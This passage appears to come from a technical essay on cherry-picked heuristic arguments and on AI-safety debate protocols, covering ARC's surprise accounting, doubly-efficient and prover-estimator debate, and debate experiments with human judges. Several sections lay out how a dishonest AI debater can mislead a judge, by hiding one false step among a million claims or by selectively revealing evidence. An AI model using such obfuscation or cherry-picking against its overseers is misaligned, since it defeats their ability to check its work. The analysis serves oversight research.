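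Selection sometimes leaves traces in the arguments. Fifty fair coins all come up heads about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, and a program could test for that. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues leaves open whether an estimator should itself notice a cherry-picked argument, or take it at face value while a separate measure marks it as poor. A test would help with simple sums. In the example with a million terms, an arguer whose selection had to pass for coin flips could reveal half the terms, with perhaps 1,400 more positives than negatives. That would move the estimate by 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 500 for the crude selection. But the test works only because we know what an honest selection of coin flips looks like, and we have no similar standard for a collection of remarks about parity, remainders and algebraic identities.

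People who audit explanations of automated decisions face a related difficulty. A counterfactual explanation tells someone which change would have altered a decision, for example that a bank would have granted the loan had the applicant earned more. There are usually many such explanations, so a company can choose the one that suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that an auditor who knows only part of the procedure that generated an explanation cannot define what would count as cherry-picking unless someone sets explicit limits on what the procedure could have been. Restricting the search also does not necessarily make the explanations look worse. The software in the paper's experiments stops at the first valid explanation it finds, and restricting the features it may change can steer it away from meaningless changes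 while leaving better explanations unexplored.

### What a sceptical buyer can infer

Economists have studied a case in which allowing for the sender's motives works perfectly. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a seller who may keep quiet about a product's quality but cannot lie about it. Buyers assume that a silent seller's product is about average for silent sellers, so any seller whose product is better than that gains by revealing its quality. Once those sellers speak, the average for silent sellers falls, and the best of those remaining have the same reason to speak. This continues until the only silent sellers left are those with the worst products, who gain nothing by revealing their quality. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller's product is of the worst quality, so they know the quality of every product.

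The same reasoning would defeat the arguer with his 100 terms. Suppose he reveals 55 positive terms. A receiver who knows that he reveals only positive terms concludes that the other 45 are negative, because he would have revealed any more positive ones. She gets 55 − 45 = 10, which is the correct sum.

For this to work, she has to know that the arguer wants a high number, has worked out every term, and could have revealed any of them without effort or penalty. She also has to know that there are 100 terms, so that she can count the missing ones, and she must be able to rely on the calculations he reveals.

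Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some bad news stays hidden when a receiver is unsure whether the sender has any information to withhold, because silence is then ambiguous. Suppose the receiver knows that the arguer had an even chance of working out each term. A term he left out may be one he never calculated, or a negative one he suppressed. The probability that it is negative is 2/3, so its expected value is −1/3. If he reveals 25 positive terms and leaves out 75, her best estimate of the total is 25 − 75/3 = 0. This is right on average, but she no longer learns the actual total.

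A limit on how much the sender may reveal also changes the problem, but doesn't always make it worse. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared the best few results from a larger batch with the same number of results taken at random. A receiver who knows about the selection may learn either more or less from the selected results than from the random ones, depending on how the data are distributed. With normally distributed noise she learns more, because the highest of many draws varies less than a single draw.

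All these results assume that the receiver correctly understands the sender's knowledge, motives and options. She can at least see which arguments are missing when they are terms of a sum, but she has no complete list of considerations such as parity. The sender might have left parity out because he was hiding it, because he never thought of it or, for some other question, because it is irrelevant. If she assumed the worst about every possible omission, she would have to reject every heuristic argument.

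### Charging an argument for its coincidences

A different approach is to grade the argument without considering who made it. The Alignment Research Center proposes to do this by *surprise accounting*, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of things in it that simply happened to work out, to the surprise that remains in the phenomenon given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

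ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but its output is always true. Without an explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible input combinations is equally likely to be true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

We might start by pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could just as well have been an AND. On random inputs, an OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so each output now has about 0.415 bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256. With the 1 bit for the explanation, the total is 107.25 bits.

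Next, we can compare the NOT gates in the two halves, which have 15 pairs of corresponding places where one could appear. In the first layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits. It implies that the two halves have a slight tendency to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" to about 78%. The total is now 107.17 bits, hardly better than before.

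The rest of the explanation is that each AND gate in the top half is matched by an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always true. The full explanation takes 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise.

A proof that checks all 256 inputs leaves no surprise in the phenomenon, but it does not improve the score, because it consists of 256 steps that each happen to come out true. Christiano and colleagues had already made this point in 2022 with a rougher score, which was the logarithm of the probability that the estimator gives to the fact, minus the length of the argument. They considered length too crude a measure because some steps are more surprising than others.

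The arguer's list of 50 positive terms does badly for the same reason. The signs of 100 coin-flip terms carry 100 bits of surprise. Listing 50 of them takes 50 bits and leaves 50 bits of surprise in the rest, so the total is still 100. A short formula that explained why those 50 terms were positive, if one existed, might take only a few bits, so a search for the lowest total surprise would select it over the list.

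The estimator still returns 50 if someone gives it the list anyway. Christiano and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that surprise accounting would help people search for good arguments to give an estimator, but would not prevent cherry-picked arguments from misleading it.

Short arguments can be selective too. Of the considerations about Fermat's last theorem for n = 4, the first two halved the estimated chance of a solution and the next two partly reversed that. An arguer who mentioned only the first two would have a short, valid and informative argument for a figure that is too low. ARC offers a partial check for omissions, which compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the phenomenon. If the two match, as they do for the circuit, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The check requires knowing how the phenomenon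 came about, and it doesn't help with the prime numbers, which were not produced by optimization. In a later overview of its research, ARC describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many details missing.

### Which quantities are at risk

Christiano and colleagues hope that only badly behaved quantities are vulnerable to cherry-picked arguments. They want an estimator whose estimate, once it has been given a good argument, stays close to the same value even if an adversary then adds misleading ones. They say that if some subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, this aim would be impossible, and the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be in question.

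A sum is well behaved if the sizes of its terms, ignoring their signs, add up to a finite number. If the powers in the infinite series are replaced by squares, so that the terms are f(x)/x², that number is about 1.64. Once someone has supplied the first 1,000 terms, the rest can move the estimate by only about 0.001, whichever of them are selected. Christiano and colleagues think that a similar condition might guarantee convergence for quantities in general, but they don't know how to define it. They are disappointed that a provable bound is not enough.

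The twin prime example suggests that the length of the arguments matters as well. An arguer can list every pair below 10,000 and double the estimate. Christiano and colleagues also mention the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶ as a target, which the heuristic puts at more than 10⁷². A list of a billion pairs would raise that estimate by a billion, far too little to notice. To change it appreciably, an arguer would need a general reason why twin primes are more or less common than expected, which would be a major discovery in number theory. So an estimate may be open to cherry-picking in principle but safe from any argument short enough for an efficient program to read.

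ARC has not solved the problem since. Its overview lists cherry-picking among the subproblems it is working on, and describes the task as making sure that the way one finds an explanation does not systematically bias the estimate. A reply on behalf of ARC under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a way to leave less room for selection. A program would learn one large explanation of a neural network during training, with about as many parameters as the network, and people would use it for all typical questions instead of picking an explanation for each. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question. Nobody who wants a particular answer would then choose the explanation, except perhaps where somebody has to supply that extra advice.

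More recent results concern accuracy. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC reports that it has reorganized its work around estimating a network's outputs more accurately than running the network on random inputs does. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success, in theory and in practice, for wide networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including permanents. These results are mildly encouraging because they show that estimates built from structure can be accurate for some quantities that are hard to compute exactly. But the problems are random instances, and no adversary chose the arguments. ARC's *AlgZoo* states the general conjecture behind the work, which is that some method of this kind can do at least as well as random sampling for any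 given amount of computation, if given suitable advice.

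## Debate between two arguers before a heuristic estimator

An arguer who hides the negative terms of a sum does less harm if somebody else has a reason to reveal them. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a debate over the estimate. Two arguers take turns, one choosing arguments to raise the estimate and the other choosing arguments to lower it. If we write E for the estimator, X for the quantity and π₁ to πₙ for the arguments in order, the result is

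max over π₁, min over π₂, max over π₃, … of E(X, π₁, …, πₙ)

Let's call the arguers High and Low. "Max" means that High picks the argument that leads to the highest final estimate, given that Low will reply as effectively as possible, and "min" means that Low does the same for the lowest estimate. The rules may limit the length of each argument. The estimator takes in everything both sides have supplied and returns a number, whereas a human or computational judge in other debates decides who was right.

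The idea is attractive because neither arguer has to be honest and nobody has to guess their motives. If High reveals the 50 positive terms in a sum of 100, Low reveals the 50 negative ones and the estimate returns to 0. Debate also works for the infinite series of +1s and −1s, where a single arguer can push the estimate as high as he likes. Each side's kth term comes at about position 2k, so after N exchanges the two have revealed roughly the first 2N terms, and their sum is close to the truth. Debate also gives each arguer a reason to look for considerations the other has left out. If High argues that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, Low gains by pointing out that one number in every pair is even.

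### When one side has larger steps

Both of those sums are symmetrical. An asymmetrical example is a sum of 300 terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so the total is 0. The estimator is given these proportions but not the value of each term, so it estimates every unrevealed term as 0. After 100 exchanges, High has revealed a hundred 2s and Low a hundred −1s, and the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100. The total of 300 random terms of this kind has a standard deviation of about 24, so the estimate is off by about four standard deviations. Low needs another 100 turns to bring the estimate back to 0.

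In a finite sum Low does catch up, because High runs out of 2s. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is an infinite series in which High never does:

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

Here s is again between 1/2 and 1, but each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Its mean is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 and its variance is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. The variance of X is therefore twice the sum of 1/x²ˢ, which is finite, so X is finite with probability 1.

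Suppose each argument calculates one term. Calculating a term doesn't change the estimator's guess about any other, so each side does best to reveal its own largest remaining term, whatever the other side does. One term in three is a 2, so the kth 2 comes at about position 3k, and High's kth argument raises the estimate by 2/(3k)ˢ. The kth −1 comes at about position 3k/2, so Low's kth argument lowers the estimate by 1/(3k/2)ˢ, which equals 2ˢ/(3k)ˢ. The kth exchange, with one argument from each side, therefore raises the estimate by

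(2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × 1/kˢ

Low's one advantage is that −1s are twice as common as 2s and so come earlier in the series, where terms have more weight. This multiplies the effect of Low's arguments by 2ˢ, which is less than 2 because s is less than 1. High's 2s count double, so every exchange leaves High ahead. The sum of 1/kˢ is infinite, so the estimate grows without limit while the true value is finite.

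Christiano and colleagues leave the example in this general form. For s = 3/4, X has a variance of about 5.2 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. High's kth argument moves the estimate by 0.877/k^(3/4) and Low's by 0.738/k^(3/4), so High's arguments are about 19% stronger.

| Exchanges | Total raised by High | Total lowered by Low | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 27 | 5 |
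| 1,000,000 | 108 | 91 | 17 |
| 100,000,000 | 348 | 293 | 55 |

The estimate is about two standard deviations from zero after 10,000 exchanges and about 24 after 100 million. It never stops growing, but it takes roughly 10,000 times as many exchanges to become ten times as large.

The error comes from one part of the series. After 10,000 exchanges, Low has reached about position 15,000 and High about position 30,000. Between them they have revealed all of the first 15,000 terms, which add up to about −0.5 if the 2s and −1s are evenly spaced. The other 5.6 comes from the 5,000 2s that High has revealed between positions 15,000 and 30,000, where Low has not yet revealed any of the 10,000 −1s. A person who noticed this could ignore those 5,000 terms and estimate X to within about 0.2, but an estimator that adds up every revealed term returns a bad estimate from the same information.

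A debate can give both sides the same number of moves, of the same length, and still favour one of them, because an argument's length is a poor guide to how far it moves the estimate. For twin primes below 10,000, listing all 205 pairs raises the estimate from about 214 to about 410. Each proven pair usually adds nearly 1, but showing that a candidate fails usually subtracts only a few hundredths, because the estimator had already given that candidate a low probability. If Low answers each of High's pairs with one failed candidate, Low takes back less than 20, and the estimate ends up above 390. When the question is how often something rare happens, examples move the estimate more than counterexamples, so a debate with equal turns will tend to overestimate.

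A proven bound doesn't fix the debate either. If we clip the running totals of the series of 2s and −1s to lie between −1 and 1, High's growing lead makes the estimator almost certain that the clipped value is 1, whatever its true value. Christiano and colleagues say a debate over a clipped series would oscillate forever in a variant of the example. They don't give details, but presumably the larger steps would have to favour High in some stretches of the series and Low in others.

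### Changing the rules

Christiano and colleagues do not consider whether different rules would help. The discussion below of unequal budgets, charges and stopping rules comes from trying them on their example.

The simplest change is to give Low two arguments for each of High's. After N rounds both have reached about position 3N with nothing missing up to that point, so the estimate is accurate. But the ratio has to be almost exactly right. If Low gets 2.1 arguments for each of High's, Low gradually pulls ahead, and by the time High has made 100 million arguments the estimate is too low by about 4.3, nearly two standard deviations. It keeps falling without limit after that. Whoever sets the budgets must therefore know how the sizes of the terms are distributed. That is possible for a constructed series, but it's hard to see what the right ratio would be for considerations such as parity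 or remainders after division by 5.

One could instead cap the total amount by which each side may move the estimate, with the same cap for both. This removes High's advantage, but it also makes the debate useless. Suppose 60 of 100 terms are +1 and 40 are −1, so the true total is 20, and the cap is 30. High raises the estimate by 30 and Low lowers it by 30, so it ends at 0, where it started. The same thing happens for any sum in which both sides can reach the cap.

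Surprise accounting penalises an argument for its content. Christiano and colleagues don't apply it to debate in their 2024 paper, but it is easy to try. In the series of 2s and −1s, a term is 2 with probability 1/3, so finding a 2 uses about 1.58 bits, while finding a −1 uses about 0.58. If both sides have the same number of bits, Low can make about 2.7 arguments for each of High's. Low needed only 2, so the estimate now falls without limit, to about −28 after 100 million arguments from High. The penalty favours the side with the weaker arguments, as we would want, but nothing ensures that it does so by the right amount.

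Ending the debate when no single argument can change the estimate much doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because steps that shrink towards zero can still add up to an infinite total. In the example with s = 3/4, a threshold of 0.001 ends the debate after about 8,400 exchanges, with the estimate at about 4.9. If we tighten the threshold to one millionth, the debate runs for about 84 million exchanges and stops at about 53, which is a much worse answer. The rule would work for a series such as f(x)/x², where the sizes of all the remaining terms add up to very little. But to know that, we need a bound on the total effect of the remaining arguments, and a run of small steps doesn't provide one.

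The last possibility is to choose the terms at random instead of letting the arguers choose them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account published by ARC, discusses this for a single estimator, though not for a debate. Its example is estimating the average of the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number, over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. An ordinary sampling method calculates the function at m random numbers and averages the results, which assumes that the other numbers are similar. The alternative guesses 0 for every number and corrects the guess only where the function has been calculated, which amounts to dividing the sum of the m results by 2³⁰ instead of by m. This estimator relies on two defaults, that the function is +1 about half the time and that its values at different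 numbers are unrelated. ARC allows it to choose the m numbers at random because it still doesn't assume that the unexamined numbers resemble the examined ones.

Random choice removes the bias, provided the program makes the draw itself, since an arguer could repeat the draw until he liked the result. In the sum of 300 terms, revealing 200 at random typically leaves an error of about 12, compared with 100 for a debate that reveals the same number. But random choice gives up most of what makes arguers useful. A million random values of the Liouville function can move the estimate by at most about 0.001. If the starting guess of 0 were badly wrong because of some pattern nobody had noticed, a random selection of individual values would hardly correct it. Somebody would have to point out the pattern, and there is no list of possible patterns to draw from at random.

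### Who speaks last

An arguer never loses by speaking last, since he can take account of everything the other side has said. In the series of 2s and −1s, speaking last gains him almost nothing. After 10,000 exchanges, one more argument moves the estimate by less than 0.001. Neither side's best choice depends on what the other has revealed, so the result would be the same if both submitted all their arguments at once.

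For the clipped series of +1s and −1s, removing the limit on the length of an argument lets whoever speaks last always swing the estimate to his own side, so the outcome of the debate depends only on who has the last turn.

An even cruder estimator defers to the longest argument it has received. Whichever of High and Low speaks last can get his way on any statement by writing more than the other did. Christiano and colleagues mention this estimator because it trivially meets a condition they are interested in, which is that nobody can permanently argue a true statement down to probability zero. A supporter of a true statement can always recover by writing more, but so can a supporter of a false one. A limit on length would not improve this estimator much, because both sides would write up to the limit and the outcome would depend on how the program breaks ties.

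Even with a reasonable estimator, the result of a debate can depend on who speaks last. Christiano and colleagues consider a statement G that refers to itself: "Whatever argument anyone gives for G, a reply can bring G's probability down to zero." If an argument makes the estimator confident of G, a critic can cite that confidence as evidence against G, since G implies that its probability can always be brought down. If the estimate then falls, a supporter can answer that this is what we should expect if G is true. Christiano and colleagues expect the estimate to go back and forth forever. They think G is probably true, in which case a critic who spoke last would defeat a true statement. They also describe a false statement whose supporter would win by speaking last. These are conjectures about an ideal estimator, since nobody has built one.

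Ordinary defeaters produce a milder version of the effect. The outcome of a debate about whether Tweety flies depends on whether the debate ends with the zoo's register or continues to the mixed-up pages. Adding a turn fixes this case but leaves the next reply unanswered.

It doesn't matter who speaks last if some argument keeps the estimate near a sensible value μ whatever arguments follow. Christiano and colleagues hope this will be possible in many ordinary cases. They do not say what it would mean for debate, but it implies that the debate must end near μ if both arguers play well. High can present the argument to keep the final estimate from being much below μ, and Low can present it to keep the estimate from being much above. This is a real advantage over having a single arguer, who could leave the argument out.

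The series of 2s and −1s has no such argument, because there are always enough terms left to move the estimate again. The number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶ probably has one, namely the usual heuristic with its known corrections. Even then, both arguers must be able to find the argument and fit it within the length limit. If only High knows it, he can stop Low from pushing the estimate far below μ, but he has no reason to mention it when the estimate is too high.

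## Debate protocols with proven guarantees and what they assume

Two debaters who present arguments to a heuristic estimator may never settle anything. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already proposed a different kind of debate, in which the two sides narrow their disagreement until a judge can decide it. It was meant to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for them to check.

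In the basic form of debate, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

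Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. There are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Bob knows it. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test every number below 16. Alice must therefore divide her claim in two, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

| Alice defends | She divides it into | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes below 16 | 4 below 8, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 3 from 8 to 15 |
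| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 2 from 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 in 12–13, and 1 in 14–15 | 1 in 14–15 |
| 1 prime in 14–15 | none at 14, and 1 at 15 | 15 is prime |

The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Her figures for the two halves must add up to the total she is defending, so if the total is false, at least one of those figures must be false too. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have found nothing to dispute.

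Sixteen numbers take four halvings, and a billion take thirty. Someone who told this judge that there are 410 twin prime pairs below 10,000 would lose after at most fourteen halvings. But a list of the 205 genuine pairs is enough to lead a heuristic estimator to an estimate of about 410.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which problems a judge can settle with the help of such debates. They model the judge as a polynomial-time program. If Alice speaks once and Bob not at all, the program can settle any problem in NP. If Bob may reply once, it can settle any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, such as whether a theory in propositional default logic has an extension. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the program can settle any problem in PSPACE.

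The theorem assumes perfect play, which may require unlimited computing power. To dispute a count of the primes below 2²⁵⁶, Bob has to know the true count in each half, and the best known method would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The theorem also lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, so it doesn't show that debate before a particular judge, such as a person, leads to the truth.

### When the last step is defeasible

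The debate about primes ends properly because nothing anyone says later can make 15 prime. Suppose Alice argues instead, from the presumption of independence, that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. Bob disputes the independence step, but taken alone it is a permitted default, so the judge has no reason to reject it. Bob can win only by mentioning parity, which he can't reach by dividing Alice's argument into smaller pieces because it isn't part of her argument. He has to introduce it himself, and Alice may then introduce something new in reply.

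The main example in the 2018 paper behaves like this too. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could reasonably think the question settled after each statement. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate run until one side resigns because it doesn't expect to change the judge's mind again. They suggest asking for the judge's opinion after every statement, since an opinion that is still changing at the end shows that the debate has failed. But the opinion may also be steady because both debaters have missed the same thing.

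Irving and colleagues had doubts about how their debate game handles arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. A debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, which makes little sense when no single point was meant to be conclusive. They propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its strength was overstated. A debater could also summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when considerations simply add together, but they are unsure about other cases.

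Random steps cause a further problem. If Alice reports a simulation of 100 coin flips that all came up heads, Bob has no false step to point to, because each flip is plausible on its own, even though the probability of 100 heads in a row is about 10⁻³⁰. The 2018 paper leaves this problem unsolved.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob may also know that an argument contains a false step but be unable to find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

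Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F using logic. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. She then supports each claim with two more of the same kind, and keeps doing this for each new claim. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

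Bob can say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano had hoped for much more, but they conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify in full. In complexity terms, this is the class MA, in which a written argument of moderate length convinces a fast checker that may use random numbers.

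### Doubly-efficient debate

In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader suggests that both debaters write out their whole arguments first, so that the honest one can always find an unsupported statement to quote. The reply is that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows what a judge can achieve within that limit.

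The debate protocols involve two AI systems, A and B, and a verifier, V, which is a simple program that can ask people questions. The task is a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, and some of those steps require human judgement. An example is drafting a contract, where every clause matters but nobody wants to pay an expert to read every draft.

In the simplest version, A writes out every step of the work, B names one step he says is wrong, and V checks only that step. A and B each need time proportional to T log T. V needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question to a person. The number of questions does not grow with T. The honest side always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the verifier and the honest debater can finish their work in a reasonable time.

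Obfuscation doesn't help A here because she has to write everything out, and B can check all of it in about the time she took to write it. V must be able to look up single steps without reading the rest, and to question separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination.

In an *interactive proof*, a fast verifier questions one powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that this is enough for every problem in PSPACE. His result holds for precisely defined computations but fails for those that consult a black box, such as human opinion. V uses two competing debaters to avoid this problem. More recently, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly-efficient proofs with a single prover to some computations that consult a black box.

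People also disagree with one another, so a second protocol treats each human answer as random:

1. At each step, A states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two, drop any whole part, and record a 1 if the result is no more than A's probability. Neither can steer the outcome if the other picks at random, which deals with the hundred heads.
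3. B may stop the debate at any step by claiming that A's probability is wrong.
4. If B stops, V asks many people about that step. B wins if their answers differ from A's probability by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise A wins.
5. If B never stops, V accepts the last bit of the record as the answer.

If A's claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is false, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to 2/5. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority result makes the verdict as reliable as we like.

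The theorem requires that small errors in the human judgements have a limited effect. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. A plan that succeeds only if a hundred judgements are all "yes" has a K of about 100, because lowering each from certain to 99% lowers the chance of success to 37%. The number of human answers V needs grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol are so large that it requires about 20 million answers on the one disputed step, though the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

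Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A carries out a plan for the review and excludes one study, predicting that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, V asks people about that study. Their answers settle whether A predicted human opinion correctly at that step, but not whether the plan overlooked something, such as the fact that journals rarely publish studies that find no effect.

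A can also propose the plan herself and justify it step by step. The theorem then covers any justification that people could verify by carefully reading all of it. The theorem treats people's judgement of a step as final, even though a default that everyone accepts now may later fail. The open problems listed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include the fallibility of human judgement and computations that have no written form short enough for people to check.

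### Prover-estimator debate

Those computations may be common. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning can be short even when the version that people could judge is far too long to produce. Debaters can then explore only part of the long version, as in the debate about primes, and obfuscation becomes a danger again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this danger by having Bob estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than look for the flaw.

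The debate begins when Alice, the prover, answers yes or no to a question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that tends to be larger when his probability favours her answer. Each round then has these moves:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a fixed number of subclaims, q.
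2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which includes how the truth of one depends on the others.
3. A program draws a set of true and false values from Bob's distribution and works out what they imply for the current claim. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

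In the last round, human judgement replaces the program's draw. Whatever Alice gains Bob loses, and the stakes rise each round.

We can try this on an obfuscated argument about factoring. Both players can quickly establish that a large number N is the product of two different primes, but neither can find them. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. In the older kind of debate, Bob has to guess which range contains the factor, and he is right one time in ten. Here he says instead that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent with his statement that N is not prime, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two.

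She now picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If a judge could settle the matter at this point, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average gain of zero. To gain on average, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

The stability assumption also protects an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose every subclaim has a true answer, and each answer given may be wrong with probability at most ε, in any combination. The division into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, for every ε. If ρ is 4 and Bob is off by 0.8 on a claim, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim to stay consistent. Alice picks that subclaim. Bob gains nothing by spreading his error out, because the stakes are four times higher in the next round. Eventually he contradicts himself or the human judge.

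The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her division is stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average whatever Bob does, where d is the number of rounds. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average earnings to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so a false argument fails even if it is unstable. A true argument may also fail if Alice can't find a stable way to present it, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish it from an unstable false one.

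### What stability excludes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies do. The claim fails if two of the eight are flawed. If we pick those two at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with twelve necessary steps is less stable. If we pick one step at random to be faulty, each step has only a 1/12 chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 12.

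They don't discuss arguments that one consideration can overturn, but their definition covers such arguments. Suppose the claim about the drug also requires that the factory still uses the formula the researchers tested. If it doesn't, all the studies are irrelevant. This condition adds only 1 to ρ, raising it to 5. With twelve separate conditions like this, ρ would be 16. An argument can therefore be stable even if it has a single decisive consideration, but having many is a problem.

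The definition never excludes an argument outright either. With q subclaims, ρ is at most q, because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one answer is wrong. But a larger ρ means that training needs more debates to get a useful signal. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, it needs on the order of 4⁵, or about a thousand, debates when ρ is 4, and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The latter is no better than picking subclaims at random in the older kind of debate.

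But the definition covers only considerations on Alice's list. The theorem assumes that correct answers to the subclaims determine the correct answer to the claim. If Alice divides her argument about neighbouring primes into facts about how common primes are, and nobody mentions parity, every subclaim can be true while the conclusion is false. She could add the subclaim "the two events are unrelated", but if Bob and the human judge don't know of a relation either, both will accept it, and Bob loses nothing by doing so.

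Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the problems people care about fall into two groups. The first contains mathematical arguments, which depend on every step and which a program such as Lean could check. The second contains scientific claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, which prover-estimator debate would handle. Heuristic arguments in mathematics belong to neither group. They have no proof for Lean to check, and a single algebraic identity reversed the estimate for Fermat's last theorem with n = 3.

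The theorem also has difficulties unrelated to defeasibility. It establishes that a suitable Bob exists and is not much larger than Alice, but the proof constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way. His size in the proof also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee concerns Alice's average reward over many questions and does not ensure that any single verdict is right. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version. Despite its title, the paper claims only to mitigate obfuscation.

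### Experiments with human and model judges

Experiments so far have used simpler debates than these. In the 2018 paper, a program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Since then, researchers have mostly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the standard version, in which experimenters assign the adviser the correct answer half the time. Earlier work found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

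*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, in which they heard from a single AI adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

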